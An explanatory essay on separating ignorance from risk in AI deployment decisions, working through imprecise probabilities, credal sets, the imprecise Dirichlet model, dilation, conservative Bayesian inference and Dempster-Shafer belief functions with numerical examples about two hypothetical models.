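# Representing ignorance separately from risk in AI safety decisions

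## Risk, ignorance and what a single probability leaves out

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is. People who build or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) use probabilities to judge whether a system might cause harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon. Some of these numbers rest on long testing and others on little more than a guess, and a reader who sees only the number cannot tell which. Economists, philosophers and statisticians have worked on this problem for about a century. Their methods include sets of probabilities, Dempster-Shafer belief functions, Subjective Logic and second-order probability, all of which represent the state of the evidence along with the likelihood. Defenders of ordinary probability reply that it can already do this if people use it properly.

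A careful analyst might be asked how likely each of two AI models is to fail on the next dangerous request. Model A failed 10 of 1,000 safety tests, perhaps by answering dangerous requests it should have refused. Nobody has tested Model B, but earlier models failed about 1% of the time. The analyst could say 1% for both. Each answer is a point estimate, which gives the probability as a single number without describing the evidence behind it.

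The analyst of Model A faces mostly risk, in the narrow sense of a chance of harm that can be estimated from the evidence. The larger problem with Model B is ignorance, a lack of evidence about how likely harm is.

### Chance, credence and expected value

Statisticians and engineers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is the chance in a process, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about the process that further evidence can reduce. Another 10,000 tests would make the estimate of Model A's failure rate more precise, but still wouldn't make it possible to predict which request will cause the next failure.

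The line between risk and ignorance depends on what people know. The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, observed that someone who could measure every circumstance of a die throw would have no use for probability, because the result would be certain. Similarly, a model's failures may look random until someone discovers that a certain phrasing causes them.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 in heads, but people also have credences in claims whose chances they don't know. Credences enter decisions through expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose each use of a model brings $1 of benefit and each failure does $60 of harm. At a failure rate of 1%, the expected value of one use is 1 − 0.01 × 60, or $0.40,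 for both Model A and Model B.

On these figures, a model is worth using if it fails less than once in 60 uses, or about 1.7% of the time. Model A's test results are direct evidence that it is below that limit, because a model with a true failure rate of 1.7% would fail ten or fewer of 1,000 tests only about one time in twenty. The same check on Model B would require testing it.

### The balance and the weight of evidence

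John Maynard Keynes described this difference in 1921. The probability of a claim expresses the balance between the evidence for it and the evidence against it. Keynes called the total amount of relevant evidence its weight. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes was unsure how much practical use the idea had, partly because it gave no rule for when to stop collecting evidence and act.

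The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) contrasts two coins. One is known to be fair, and about half of a hundred tosses have come up heads. The other has an unknown bias, and nobody has seen it tossed. Most people would put the probability of heads at 0.5 for each, relying on data for the fair coin and only on symmetry for the other. A probability of 0.5 can also come from evidence that has some weight but conflicts, as when one reliable witness reports that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable one reports that it favours tails.

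The amount of evidence doesn't fully describe a person's uncertainty either, as an example from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin shows. The example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, involves a spectator and three tennis matches. In the first match, the spectator knows that the players are evenly matched. In the second, the spectator has never heard of either player. In the third, the spectator knows that one player is far better but not which one. Each player's probability of winning is 0.5 in all three matches, even though the spectator knows that the third will be lopsided.

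Defenders of precise probabilities have a good answer to part of this, based on what the philosopher Brian Skyrms calls resiliency, meaning how firmly a probability holds when new evidence arrives. Suppose each model takes 100 new tests and fails 10. Model A's failure rate rises from 1% to 20 in 1,100, or about 1.8%. An analyst who treats the record of earlier models as equivalent to 100 tests of Model B, with one failure, would raise Model B's estimate from 1% to 11 in 200, or 5.5%. The analyst's full set of probabilities, including what each would become after further evidence, therefore contains the difference between the models, but a report that gives only the 1% omits it. Replacing a richer representation of uncertainty with a point estimate is called collapse.

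The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that resiliency gives no reason to prefer a bet on the fair coin, since both coins still have a probability of 0.5. A rule that favoured resilient probabilities would depart from orthodox theory as much as the rival methods do. Another objection to precise probabilities is that they leave no room to suspend judgement. If a bet has an expected value of $5 for one side, it has an expected value of −$5 for the other, so a person with a precise probability must always find at least one side acceptable. Someone who knows nothing might reasonably want to refuse both. This objection seems stronger for beliefs than for actions, because a developer has to either release a model or hold it back, whatever anyone believes.

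### Knight on risk and uncertainty

Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits, and thought the answer lay in a distinction that the word "risk" blurred. Knight used "risk" for cases where people know, from calculation or past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for cases too nearly unique to be grouped this way. Many writers now use "uncertainty" for both, so "ignorance" is the clearer name for the decision-maker's state in the second kind of case.

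Champagne makers lose some bottles to bursting. Knight assumed that the share lost was nearly constant, which made the loss a production cost, like wages. Fire insurance also turns uncertain losses into a regular cost, by pooling many building owners. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such pool, and instead makes an estimate and then judges how far to trust it.

Model A looks like a case an insurer could handle, provided that the 1,000 tests resemble the requests real users will send. Model B is harder to classify because its 1% figure comes from earlier models and is reliable only to the extent that those models resemble Model B. Knight remarked that one can always find a class of similar cases by defining similarity loosely enough. If Model B was trained in a new way or can do things the earlier models could not, the figure may be of little use.

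Pooling also works differently when the failure rate is unknown. Suppose Model B's rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which averages to 1%. Over a million uses, on the earlier figures, the developer gains $940,000 at the lower rate and loses $140,000 at the higher one. The average is a gain of $400,000, the same as for a known rate of 1%. But more uses will not bring the result closer to that average, because every use shares the same unknown rate.

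Expected value still handles this case well if the analyst includes both possible rates in the calculation. A thousand tests would almost certainly show which rate is true, and the developer could then drop the model in the bad case. That raises the expected gain from $400,000 to about $470,000, so the tests are worth up to about $70,000. An analyst who had written down only "1%" could not calculate what the tests are worth.

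Knight held that in an isolated decision, people act the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable. They express their opinion as a probability and act on it. Knight doubted that sensible people often treat a case as isolated, except when a decision stakes their whole fortune or life. This is awkward for anyone who cites Knight to justify treating catastrophic AI risks differently, since a decision that could end in catastrophe looks like one of these isolated cases. But Knight also thought that action depends as much on confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about isolated decisions.

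### Ellsberg's two urns

Forty years later, Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) made the question more precise with an example of two urns, each containing 100 balls that are either red or black. The known urn holds exactly 50 of each colour. The unknown urn holds them in an undisclosed proportion. A bet pays $100 if the player draws the named colour and nothing otherwise.

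Most people who considered the bets preferred the known urn to the unknown one, both when the winning colour was red and when it was black.

Let r be the probability that a player gives to drawing red from the unknown urn, so that black has probability 1 − r. A bet on either colour from the known urn has an expected value of $50. Preferring the known urn for red means 100r < 50, so r < 0.5. Preferring it for black means 100(1 − r) < 50, so r > 0.5, and no value of r satisfies both conditions. If r is 0.4, for example, a bet on red from the unknown urn is worth $40, which fits the first preference, but a bet on black is worth $60, so the player should prefer the unknown urn for black. If r is 0.5, every bet is worth $50 and the player should not mind which urn to use.

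An ordinary dislike of gambling cannot explain the pattern. Every bet has the same two prizes, so only the probabilities can make one bet better than another, however much the player values $100. The choices therefore conflict with the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage. He had proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if using a single set of probabilities to maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much they value each outcome. Some people, including Savage himself, kept to these choices after thinking them over.

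These people may be making a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, suggest that they carry over a habit from ordinary life, where a person who offers a bet may have rigged the odds, to experiments where the urns are not rigged and the habit is misplaced. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argue that anyone who accepts the choices as rational must accept odd behaviour elsewhere, such as avoiding information or letting money already lost affect a new decision.

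Their case is stronger if the player can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. The chance of winning from the unknown urn is then exactly one half, whatever the urn contains, so the player has little reason to fear that urn. But this remedy requires two opposite bets to choose between, and a developer worried about Model B has no matching bet that pays out when the model fails.

On the other reading, the players respond sensibly to ignorance. Ellsberg described their behaviour as deliberate and orderly, and suggested that they act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate. A player might value a bet on each colour in the unknown urn at $40. The implied chances add up to only 80%, so they are not probabilities, but they are consistently cautious. Ellsberg's pattern is common in experiments, though this does not show whether it is wise. The Stanford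 Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some experiments that found it less often than people usually suppose.

The mistake reading is more persuasive for urns than for AI models, where the odds may really be stacked. A model can do well on tests and badly in use, and the developer who reports the tests has an interest in the result. But someone who expects this should simply assign a higher probability of failure, which ordinary probability allows. Both readings are also compatible with recording how much evidence there is, if only to decide whether to look for more.

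### Three decisions and four requirements

Deploying a model means making it available to users or using it inside an organisation. Scaling means training a more capable model, usually with more computing power. Pausing means halting training or release temporarily, for instance until better safeguards exist.

Some developers tie these decisions to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their policy calls for stronger safeguards. A threshold might be the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. A developer may also write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both depend on evidence, and a developer may find no dangerous ability either because the model lacks it or because the tests were poor.

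To help with such decisions, a representation of uncertainty has to distinguish a lack of evidence from balanced evidence, so that an untested model is not described in the same way as one with strong results pointing both ways. It also has to allow for updating on new data. As results for Model B come in, the record of earlier models should count for less, at a justifiable rate.

Combining evidence from several sources is hard when we don't know how the sources are related. If a developer and an outside auditor both report good results but ran the same tests, the second report adds almost nothing. Ignorance about how safeguards are related can also matter a great deal. Suppose a model has two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. Both fail together once in 10,000 cases if their failures are independent, but once in 100 if the same trick defeats both. By a general rule in the Stanford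 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two failure rates alone show only that the chance of both failing is between 0 and 1%.

Finally, the representation has to help someone make a decision. An analyst could say that every new model has a chance of causing harm somewhere between 0 and 1. This would always be true, but it would not help a developer decide whether to release Model B, test it first or withhold it.

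## Sets of probabilities: imprecise probability and credal sets

An analyst who cannot tell whether Model B has a 0.5% or a 1.5% chance of failing on the next dangerous request can keep both probabilities, along with every other probability the evidence allows. A credal set is the set of all probability distributions that a person treats as compatible with the evidence. The smallest probability of a claim across the set is the claim's lower probability, and the largest is its upper probability. "Imprecise probability" is the general name for methods that work this way.

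A person with a precise probability has a credal set with one member, so the lower and upper probabilities are equal. That suits Ellsberg's known urn, where red has a chance of 0.5. For the unknown urn, someone who cannot rule out any mix of colours has a lower probability of 0 for red and an upper probability of 1. An interval from 0 to 1 is called vacuous and expresses complete ignorance.

When new evidence arrives, the analyst updates each member of the credal set separately by Bayes' rule. A member's new probability for a claim is its old probability for the claim and the evidence together, divided by its old probability for the evidence. Suppose again that Model B's failure rate is either 0.1% or 1.9%, and that the members of the set give the higher rate probabilities from 20% to 80%. The chance of a failure on the next request is then between 0.46% and 1.54%. Now suppose Model B passes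 100 tests in a row, which has a chance of about 90% at the lower rate and about 15% at the higher one. Bayes' rule lowers the 20% probability to 4% and the 80% probability to 39%, so the chance of a failure on the next request falls to between 0.17% and 0.81%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that an interval only summarizes the set. For the unknown urn, red and black both have the interval from 0 to 1, but in each member of the set the two probabilities add up to 1. The two intervals alone don't include that connection.

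### Walley's buying and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley explained lower and upper probabilities through betting. In the older theory of Bruno de Finetti, each person has one fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if Model B fails on the next request and nothing otherwise. They would either buy or sell the ticket at that price, which is their probability of failure. Walley's 1991 book, which built on work by C.A.B. Smith, allowed two prices. The highest price at which a person would buy the ticket is the lower probability of failure, and the lowest price at which they would sell it is the upper probability. An analyst might buy at up to 10 cents, sell at 40 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between.

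The prices must still be coherent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* gives four conditions for this. A person should accept any bet that is certain to win and refuse any that is certain to lose. If two bets are acceptable, so is the pair, and an acceptable bet stays acceptable at higher or lower stakes. Someone who would pay 60 cents for the ticket on failure and 50 cents for a ticket on no failure violates these conditions, because the pair costs $1.10 and always pays $1. A person's buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower probabilities of some credal set. This result gives credal sets almost the same foundation as de Finetti gave precise probabilities, although different sets can produce the same prices.

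The result depends on the freedom to refuse a bet. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) shows that without this freedom, the analyst can be forced into a sure loss. The analyst who sells the failure ticket at 40 cents would pay up to 60 cents for the opposite ticket, since the two bets have the same payoffs. Suppose that anyone who refuses to buy at a price must sell at that price. A bookmaker offers the failure ticket at 20 cents and the opposite ticket at 70 cents. The analyst refuses both, so she must sell both for a total of 90 cents, and she then owes $1 whatever happens. Under that rule, she can avoid a sure loss only by having a single price for each ticket.

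A developer who must either release a model or withhold it is closer to de Finetti's bettor, who has to take a side, than to Walley's, who can refuse. Being free to refuse may also be a drawback. The philosopher Adam Elga has pointed out that a person could turn down two bets that together guarantee a profit. These problems concern how to act, but a more direct problem for the betting interpretation is that a gap between prices does not always come from ignorance. People may also leave a gap because they fear that the other party knows more than they do, as in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation of Ellsberg's results.

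### Levi on indeterminate belief

The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished two reasons why someone might give a probability as "between 10% and 40%". The person may have a precise opinion but be unable to put an exact figure on it, which Levi called imprecise belief. Or the person may have no precise opinion because the evidence doesn't support one, in which case even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't reveal an exact figure. Levi called this indeterminate belief and thought it the more interesting case.

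The difference affects what a credal set can justify. If Ellsberg's players have a precise probability that they cannot quite identify, they should bet according to it, but most of them do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Katie Steele, a credal set makes sense of these choices only if the players' beliefs are indeterminate.

Levi also thought that one person could be torn between opinions, as a committee can. Suppose two reviewers agree that a model's two safeguards fail independently, but one puts each failure rate at 1% and the other at 9%. Averaging their opinions gives each safeguard a 5% chance of failing and a 0.41% chance that both fail together. Independent safeguards with a 5% failure rate would both fail only 0.25% of the time, so the average no longer treats the failures as independent. A set that contains only the two reviewers' opinions preserves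 independence, because each opinion in it does.

A defender of precise probabilities can reply that the average is correct. If one safeguard fails, that is evidence for the second reviewer's higher rate, which raises the probability that the other safeguard will fail too. Levi could not easily object, because his theory required a credal set to include every weighted average of its members.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

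Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model calculates lower and upper probabilities from counts. With two outcomes, failure and success, it starts from an ordinary Bayesian method. The analyst chooses a beta distribution as the prior, the probability distribution held before the tests. This prior has the same effect as s earlier observations, of which a share t were failures. After k failures in n tests, the probability that the next request causes a failure is (k + st)/(n + s).

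The imprecise model fixes s but admits every t between 0 and 1. The two extremes of t give the bounds:

- lower probability = k/(n + s)
- upper probability = (k + s)/(n + s)

With s = 2, Model A's 10 failures in 1,000 tests give a failure probability between 10/1,002 and 12/1,002, or about 1.0% to 1.2%. The untested Model B has a vacuous interval, from 0/2 to 2/2, or 0% to 100%. If Model B then passes 100 tests, its interval narrows to between 0 and 2/102, or about 2%. The choice of s has little effect on Model A's interval but a large effect on Model B's upper bound after the 100 tests.

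| Evidence | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 10 failures in 1,000 tests | 1.0% to 1.1% | 1.0% to 1.2% | 0.9% to 10% |
| Model B: no tests | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| Model B: no failures in 100 tests | 0 to 1.0% | 0 to 2.0% | 0 to 50% |
| Model B: 10 failures in 100 tests | 9.9% to 10.9% | 9.8% to 11.8% | 5% to 55% |

We can think of s as a number of extra observations whose results nobody has seen. The lower probability is calculated as if they were all successes, and the upper probability as if they were all failures. The width of the interval is s/(n + s), so it takes s tests to halve the initial ignorance. If s is close to 0, a failure on the first test makes another almost certain. If s is very large, no realistic number of tests narrows the interval much.

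The usual values of s are 1 and 2. Bernard's main argument for them in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2006) is that the resulting intervals contain the answers of other respectable methods. With s = 1, for example, the bounds match the limits that standard confidence methods give for the next observation. With s = 2 and two outcomes, the middle of the interval is (k + 1)/(n + 2), the answer from a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. Bernard regarded the choice as unsettled and was still looking for a principle that would put an upper limit on s. None of these arguments concerns what testers know about a particular system.

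One clear advantage of the imprecise Dirichlet model over a precise prior is that it gives the same interval for the chance of failure however the analyst divides the outcomes. A precise prior that treats "failure" and "success" evenly gives the untested Model B a 1/2 chance of failing. If the analyst divides success into "refusal" and "safe answer" and treats all three outcomes evenly, the chance drops to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about Model B.

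It also assumes that past and future requests are random draws from the same population, with a fixed failure rate. This assumption fails when users search for a model's weak points or when a developer changes the model after testing it. The interval is then too narrow, and increasing s is not a principled way to fix it.

An analyst who admits every t also ignores the record of earlier models. After 10 failures in 100 tests, the interval for Model B is 9.8% to 11.8%, whereas the analyst who counted the earlier record as 100 tests arrived at 5.5%. Walley's more general version restricts both s and t. An analyst might let t range from 0.5% to 5%, to reflect doubt about what the earlier record shows, and let s range from 2 to 100, to reflect doubt about how much that record should count. Model B's interval is then 0.5% to 5% before testing and 0.01% to 2.5% after 100 clean tests. This version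 seems better suited to a new AI model, which usually has some relevant history, but the analyst must choose lower and upper limits for both s and t instead of a single number.

The same data can also be informative about one question and nearly uninformative about another. Bernard considers 100 observations in which some event never happens. With s = 1, the chance that the event happens next time is at most 1%. But the probability that its true rate is above one in a thousand can still be anything from 0 to about 0.9. A developer who wants to rule out a rare and serious failure would learn very little from 100 tests without one.

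### Belief inertia

The imprecise Dirichlet model admits every starting opinion about the failure rate, but s limits how much weight that opinion carries against the data. Without such a limit, new data may never narrow a credal set. In the earlier example with possible failure rates of 0.1% and 1.9%, suppose the analyst now admits every probability from 0 to 1 for the higher rate. After 100 clean tests, a starting probability of 90% falls to 59%, but one of 98.2% falls to 90%, so the updated set still contains 90%.

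The same holds at every point in the interval. Let x be a member's initial probability for the higher rate, and let a and b be the chances of the test results at the higher and lower rates. After the test, the member's probability is ax/(ax + b(1 − x)). This equals 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1, and it takes every value in between as x rises. The evidence changes the probability of every member except the two extremes, yet the interval is still 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

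James Joyce, a prominent defender of credal sets, accepts inertia in cases of extreme ignorance. He argues that someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias also has no view about how tosses should change their mind. Even 500 heads in 1,000 tosses would then not change their probability interval for the next toss. Walley was also untroubled by inertia, since a vacuous starting point contains almost no claims from which to learn.

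Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* argues that the problem is much wider than this, and proves that excluding extreme opinions is not enough to solve it. Suppose the analyst admits only priors that give the untested Model B a chance of failure between 1% and 60%. One of these priors is equivalent to a million earlier tests, half of which were failures. A thousand clean tests would move it only from 50% to 49.95%. Other priors in the set move even less, so together they still cover the whole range from 1% to 60%, whatever the tests show.

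Vallinder then extends the argument to nearly all beliefs. The argument is against the view that a credal set should contain exactly the probability functions that the evidence permits. Before a person has any evidence, only weak rules apply. One is that someone who knows the chance of an event should adopt that chance as their credence, but this rule does not make any chance more likely than another before the chance is known. So on this view, every claim that logic leaves open starts with an interval from 0 to 1.

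Noticing that a coin is symmetrical helps narrow the interval only if the person already believes that irrelevant details, such as the time of day, don't affect the toss. Deferring to an expert helps only if the person has reason to think that the expert really is one. The intervals for these background claims also start at 0 to 1, and the person has no way to narrow them either. Vallinder concludes that the interval for any claim stays vacuous unless the evidence logically proves or disproves the claim. On this view, 1,000 tests of Model A would provide no information about the next request.

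Supporters of imprecise probability could add rules that exclude more priors. But they rejected precise probabilities because a precise figure goes beyond the evidence, and Vallinder argues that the new rules would too. Supporters could also drop any prior that had assigned the observed results a very low probability. That would restore learning, but the outcome could depend on the order in which the evidence arrived, and sometimes no priors would be left.

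Bradley replies that Vallinder's conclusion follows only for some kinds of ignorance. A truly vacuous set includes bizarre priors, such as one that becomes nearly certain of tails after the coin lands heads, and someone who takes such priors seriously should not expect to learn. People who toss a coin or test a model usually know something about the structure of the problem, for instance that the order of the results doesn't matter. Bradley therefore considers only priors that update on observed frequencies. Each has a starting probability and a number that measures how strongly it resists change from new data. Learning fails entirely because the set includes priors with arbitrarily high resistance, and extreme starting probabilities do no harm. Setting a maximum resistance, s, gives the imprecise Dirichlet model, which allows learning even though its interval for the first observation is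 still 0 to 1.

This makes learning possible again, but part of Vallinder's point remains, because no evidence about Model B determines the maximum. Bradley considers it a matter of how cautious a person is. That is easy to accept for private beliefs but harder for a safety decision. On the earlier figures, Model B was worth using if it failed less than once in 60 uses. Its upper probability of failure drops below that level after 119 clean tests if s is 2, and after 5,901 if s is 100. A developer who chooses s is in effect choosing how much testing to require, and outsiders cannot judge the interval without knowing s.

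Another solution, suggested by Vallinder, is to give each member of the set a weight that changes with the evidence. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the members near 0.5 would have most of the weight, even if the set still stretched from 0 to 1. These weights add back much of the structure of an ordinary probability distribution.

### Dilation

Evidence can also widen an interval, an effect called dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Roger White. Suppose you know nothing about a claim X, but White knows whether it is true. He takes a fair coin and writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. He uses paint to hide which side is heads. He then tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" showing.

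Before the toss, your probability for heads was exactly 0.5. Now that "X" is showing, you know the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false. Suppose a member of your credal set gives X a probability of x. Under that member, the probability of heads with "X" showing was x/2, and the probability of tails with "X" showing was (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, so the member's new probability for heads is x/2 divided by 1/2, which is x. Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, your probability for heads has widened from 0.5 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. If "not X" had shown, each member would have moved to 1 − x, and the interval would have been the same.

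The example is artificial, but a test of unknown reliability has the same structure. Suppose long experience shows that half of all models of a certain type have a hidden flaw. A new detector gives the right verdict with the same probability whether or not the flaw is present, but all anyone knows about that probability is that it lies between 40% and 90%. If the detector reports a flaw, the probability of a flaw goes from 50% to an interval of 40% to 90%. If it reports no flaw, the interval is 10% to 60%. Either result leaves the developer with a less precise probability than before the test.

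White had two complaints about results like this. The first is that if you know nothing about X, the label on the coin seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. Defenders of credal sets answer that the label would be irrelevant only if X had a probability of exactly 0.5. Someone who was 90% sure of X would rightly become 90% sure of heads on seeing "X". If you cannot say how likely X is, you cannot say how strongly the label supports heads.

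The second complaint is based on philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which holds that your present credence should match what you expect your future credence to be. You know before the toss that your interval will be 0 to 1 whichever label shows, so by the principle it should already be 0 to 1. That is absurd for a coin you know to be fair.

The usual reply is that the principle holds for each member of the set. A member that gives X a probability of 0.9 will move to 0.9 if "X" shows and to 0.1 if "not X" shows. Each label has a chance of one half, so the expected future probability is 0.5, as the principle requires. The two possible intervals are identical, but the sets behind them differ because the members have moved in opposite directions. This is a good reply for anyone who keeps the whole set, but it doesn't help a decision-maker who receives only the interval.

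White's argument still has defenders. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that combining Joyce's account with the principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs, so supporters must either give a strong reason to reject it or accept precise credences in White's case. Fischer (2025), in *Time-slice Bayesianism as a potential solution to the problem of dilation*, favours a form of the view that what a person should believe at one time doesn't depend on their beliefs at other times. That view weakens the link between present and future credences that White relies on. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider whether a different updating rule, or a ban on the credal sets that dilate, could avoid the problem.

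Dilation may matter most for deciding whether to gather evidence. Before White's toss, you would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. After seeing either label, your highest buying price is zero. If someone offers you the ticket for 40 cents, you may prefer to buy it without looking at the label. *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* (Pedersen and Wheeler, 2015) uses the name Good's Principle, after the statistician I. J. Good, for the rule that people should postpone a final decision whenever they can first learn the result of a relevant experiment at no cost. Your preference seems to violate this rule. A developer who judged models by the worst end of the interval could likewise have a reason to avoid the new detector, which would be a bad incentive in a safety policy.

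Dilation cannot happen if the evidence is irrelevant to the claim under every member of the set. A complete account of when it does happen is harder to give. Nielsen and Stewart's *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* found errors in general conditions that Pedersen and Wheeler had proposed. The width of an interval is an unreliable measure of how much evidence someone has, because relevant evidence can widen it, as the detector's report did.

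### Conservative Bayesian inference

Reliability engineers have to choose a prior when they assess software for tasks such as shutting down a nuclear reactor. They can rarely defend a complete probability distribution over the software's failure rate, but they may be able to defend one or two facts about that distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only those facts, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the result for the least favourable one. The priors that fit form a credal set, and the reported figure is a bound on the results they give.

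Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that Model B's failure rate is at most 0.5%, and will not say anything more about the rate. Before any tests, the least favourable prior puts 80% probability on a rate of exactly 0.5% and 20% on a rate of 100%. The chance of a failure on the next request could then be as high as 20.4%.

After 100 clean tests, that prior is no longer the worst, because a model that always failed could not have passed. The least favourable prior now puts the 20% on a failure rate of about 1.6%, which is high enough to matter but still gives the model a fair chance of passing all 100 tests. The worst-case chance of a failure on the next request drops to about 0.58%. The imprecise Dirichlet model gave a higher upper probability for the same tests, about 2%, because it does not include the assessor's initial 80%.

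The assessor can also use the method to find a minimum confidence that Model B's failure rate is below the limit of one failure in 60 uses. The least favourable prior puts 80% probability on a failure rate of 0.5% and 20% on a rate just above the limit. The chance of 100 tests without a failure is about 61% at the first rate and 19% at the second. By Bayes' rule, the assessor's confidence after 100 such tests is at least 0.8 × 0.61/(0.8 × 0.61 + 0.2 × 0.19), or about 93%. After 300 it is at least 99%. An assessor who began with 50% confidence in the 0.5% rate would reach about 76% after 100 tests without a failure and 97% after 300.

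The assessor can learn from tests with this set of priors because each prior gives substantial weight to low failure rates, which Vallinder's restriction on the average did not guarantee. If the assessor removed the 80% and admitted every prior, some would put all their weight on rates above the limit, and no number of clean tests would raise the minimum confidence above zero. A milder form of inertia remains even with the 80%. Because one prior puts all of that 80% on a rate of exactly 0.5%, the worst-case chance of failure on the next request never falls below 0.5%, however many tests Model B passes. To support a stronger claim, the assessor would have to start with some confidence in a lower rate.

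The initial confidence therefore needs evidence of its own. For conventional software, engineers can point to a simple design, code inspection and the record of similar products built to the same standard. A large AI model learns its behaviour in training, and inspecting its internal workings reveals much less about how it will behave. An assessor of Model B would have to rely more on earlier models, whose relevance was already in doubt.

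## Belief and plausibility: Dempster-Shafer theory

Dempster-Shafer theory starts with evidence rather than the probabilities used in a credal set. The assessor records how much of the evidence supports a claim, how much opposes it and how much does neither. The statistician Arthur Dempster published the mathematics in 1967, and Glenn Shafer built a general theory of evidence on it in a 1976 book. *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) lists risk analysis, medicine and machine learning among its later uses.

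Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends Dempster-Shafer theory for judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe. "P(doom)" is the informal name for the probability a person assigns to such a catastrophe. Lohn argues that ignorance matters far more than randomness in this question, and that asking only for a probability mixes the two.

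### Mass, belief and plausibility

Lohn describes a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. The next roll has a 1/6 chance of landing on the star you have seen, a 2/6 chance on one of the blank sides you have seen, and a 3/6 chance on a side you have not seen.

These three numbers are masses. A mass is the share of the evidence that supports a set of outcomes without favouring any smaller part of that set. "Star" has a mass of 1/6, "no star" has 2/6, and the set containing both outcomes has 3/6. Masses add up to 1. If each mass belongs to a set with only one outcome, the masses form an ordinary probability distribution.

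Two quantities follow from the masses:

- belief in a claim = the total mass of all sets in which every outcome makes the claim true
- plausibility of a claim = the total mass of all sets in which at least one outcome makes the claim true

Belief in a star is therefore 1/6, and its plausibility is 1/6 + 3/6, or 4/6. Plausibility also equals one minus the belief in the opposite claim. The gap of 3/6 between belief and plausibility is due to ignorance. Someone who had seen none of the sides would give all the mass to the set of both outcomes, so belief in a star would be 0 and its plausibility 1. This is called the vacuous case.

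Lohn gives 1/3 as a reasonable probability of a star, because one of the three visible sides has one. This estimate lies between belief and plausibility but, unlike them, requires assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones.

When there are more than two outcomes, mass can support a set of outcomes without supporting any one of them. *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2000) describes a murder witness who is 70% reliable and reports that the killer was a man. If Phil and Tom are the only male suspects, the set {Phil, Tom} has a mass of 0.7, and belief in each man's guilt is zero. The other 0.3 covers the possibility that the witness is unreliable, and it supports nobody. If Phil turns out to be innocent, the whole 0.7 moves to Tom.

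A Bayesian who started with even odds on the killer's sex would put the probability of a man at 0.85, which is 0.7 plus half of the remaining 0.3. Smets objects that nothing in the testimony supports the extra 0.15, which would be relevant only if the killer had been picked at random from a half-male population. The Bayesian can answer that 0.85 is the better figure for a bet, and that 0.7 measures something else. Both are right, and much of the dispute over belief functions is about which quantity people need.

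### Triplets for AI catastrophe

For a question with two answers, Lohn writes the masses as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is C + I. An expert who says "20%" could mean [0.2, 0, 0.8], with some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, or [0.2, 0.8, 0], with no ignorance. An analyst who considers an expert who means the second only 30% reliable can multiply C and N by 0.3 and move the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

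Triplets suggest that some people who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe may have the same belief in it. In one study, a group of sceptics put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.001, and a group of concerned participants put it at 0.25. Lohn converts a triplet to a probability by the formula C/(C + N), which ignores I. The sceptics' figure could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have a belief in catastrophe of 0.0005. They would disagree about the evidence against it, and so about its plausibility, which would be about 0.5 for the sceptics and almost 1 for the concerned group.

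Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility. Nobody asked the groups for triplets, and the reasons they gave suggest that their beliefs did differ. The concerned participants gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to happen slowly. Lohn infers that C was high in the concerned group and N was high among the sceptics.

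The brief recommends continuing to ask experts for a probability and adding two questions, one about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and one about the strength of the evidence against it. Lohn expects that the answers may produce alarmingly high plausibilities and so motivate stronger policies. But high plausibility alone would be a poor reason for action, because any claim that nobody has studied is highly plausible in this sense. For example, the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives catastrophe a plausibility of 0.997 and "no catastrophe" a plausibility of 0.999.

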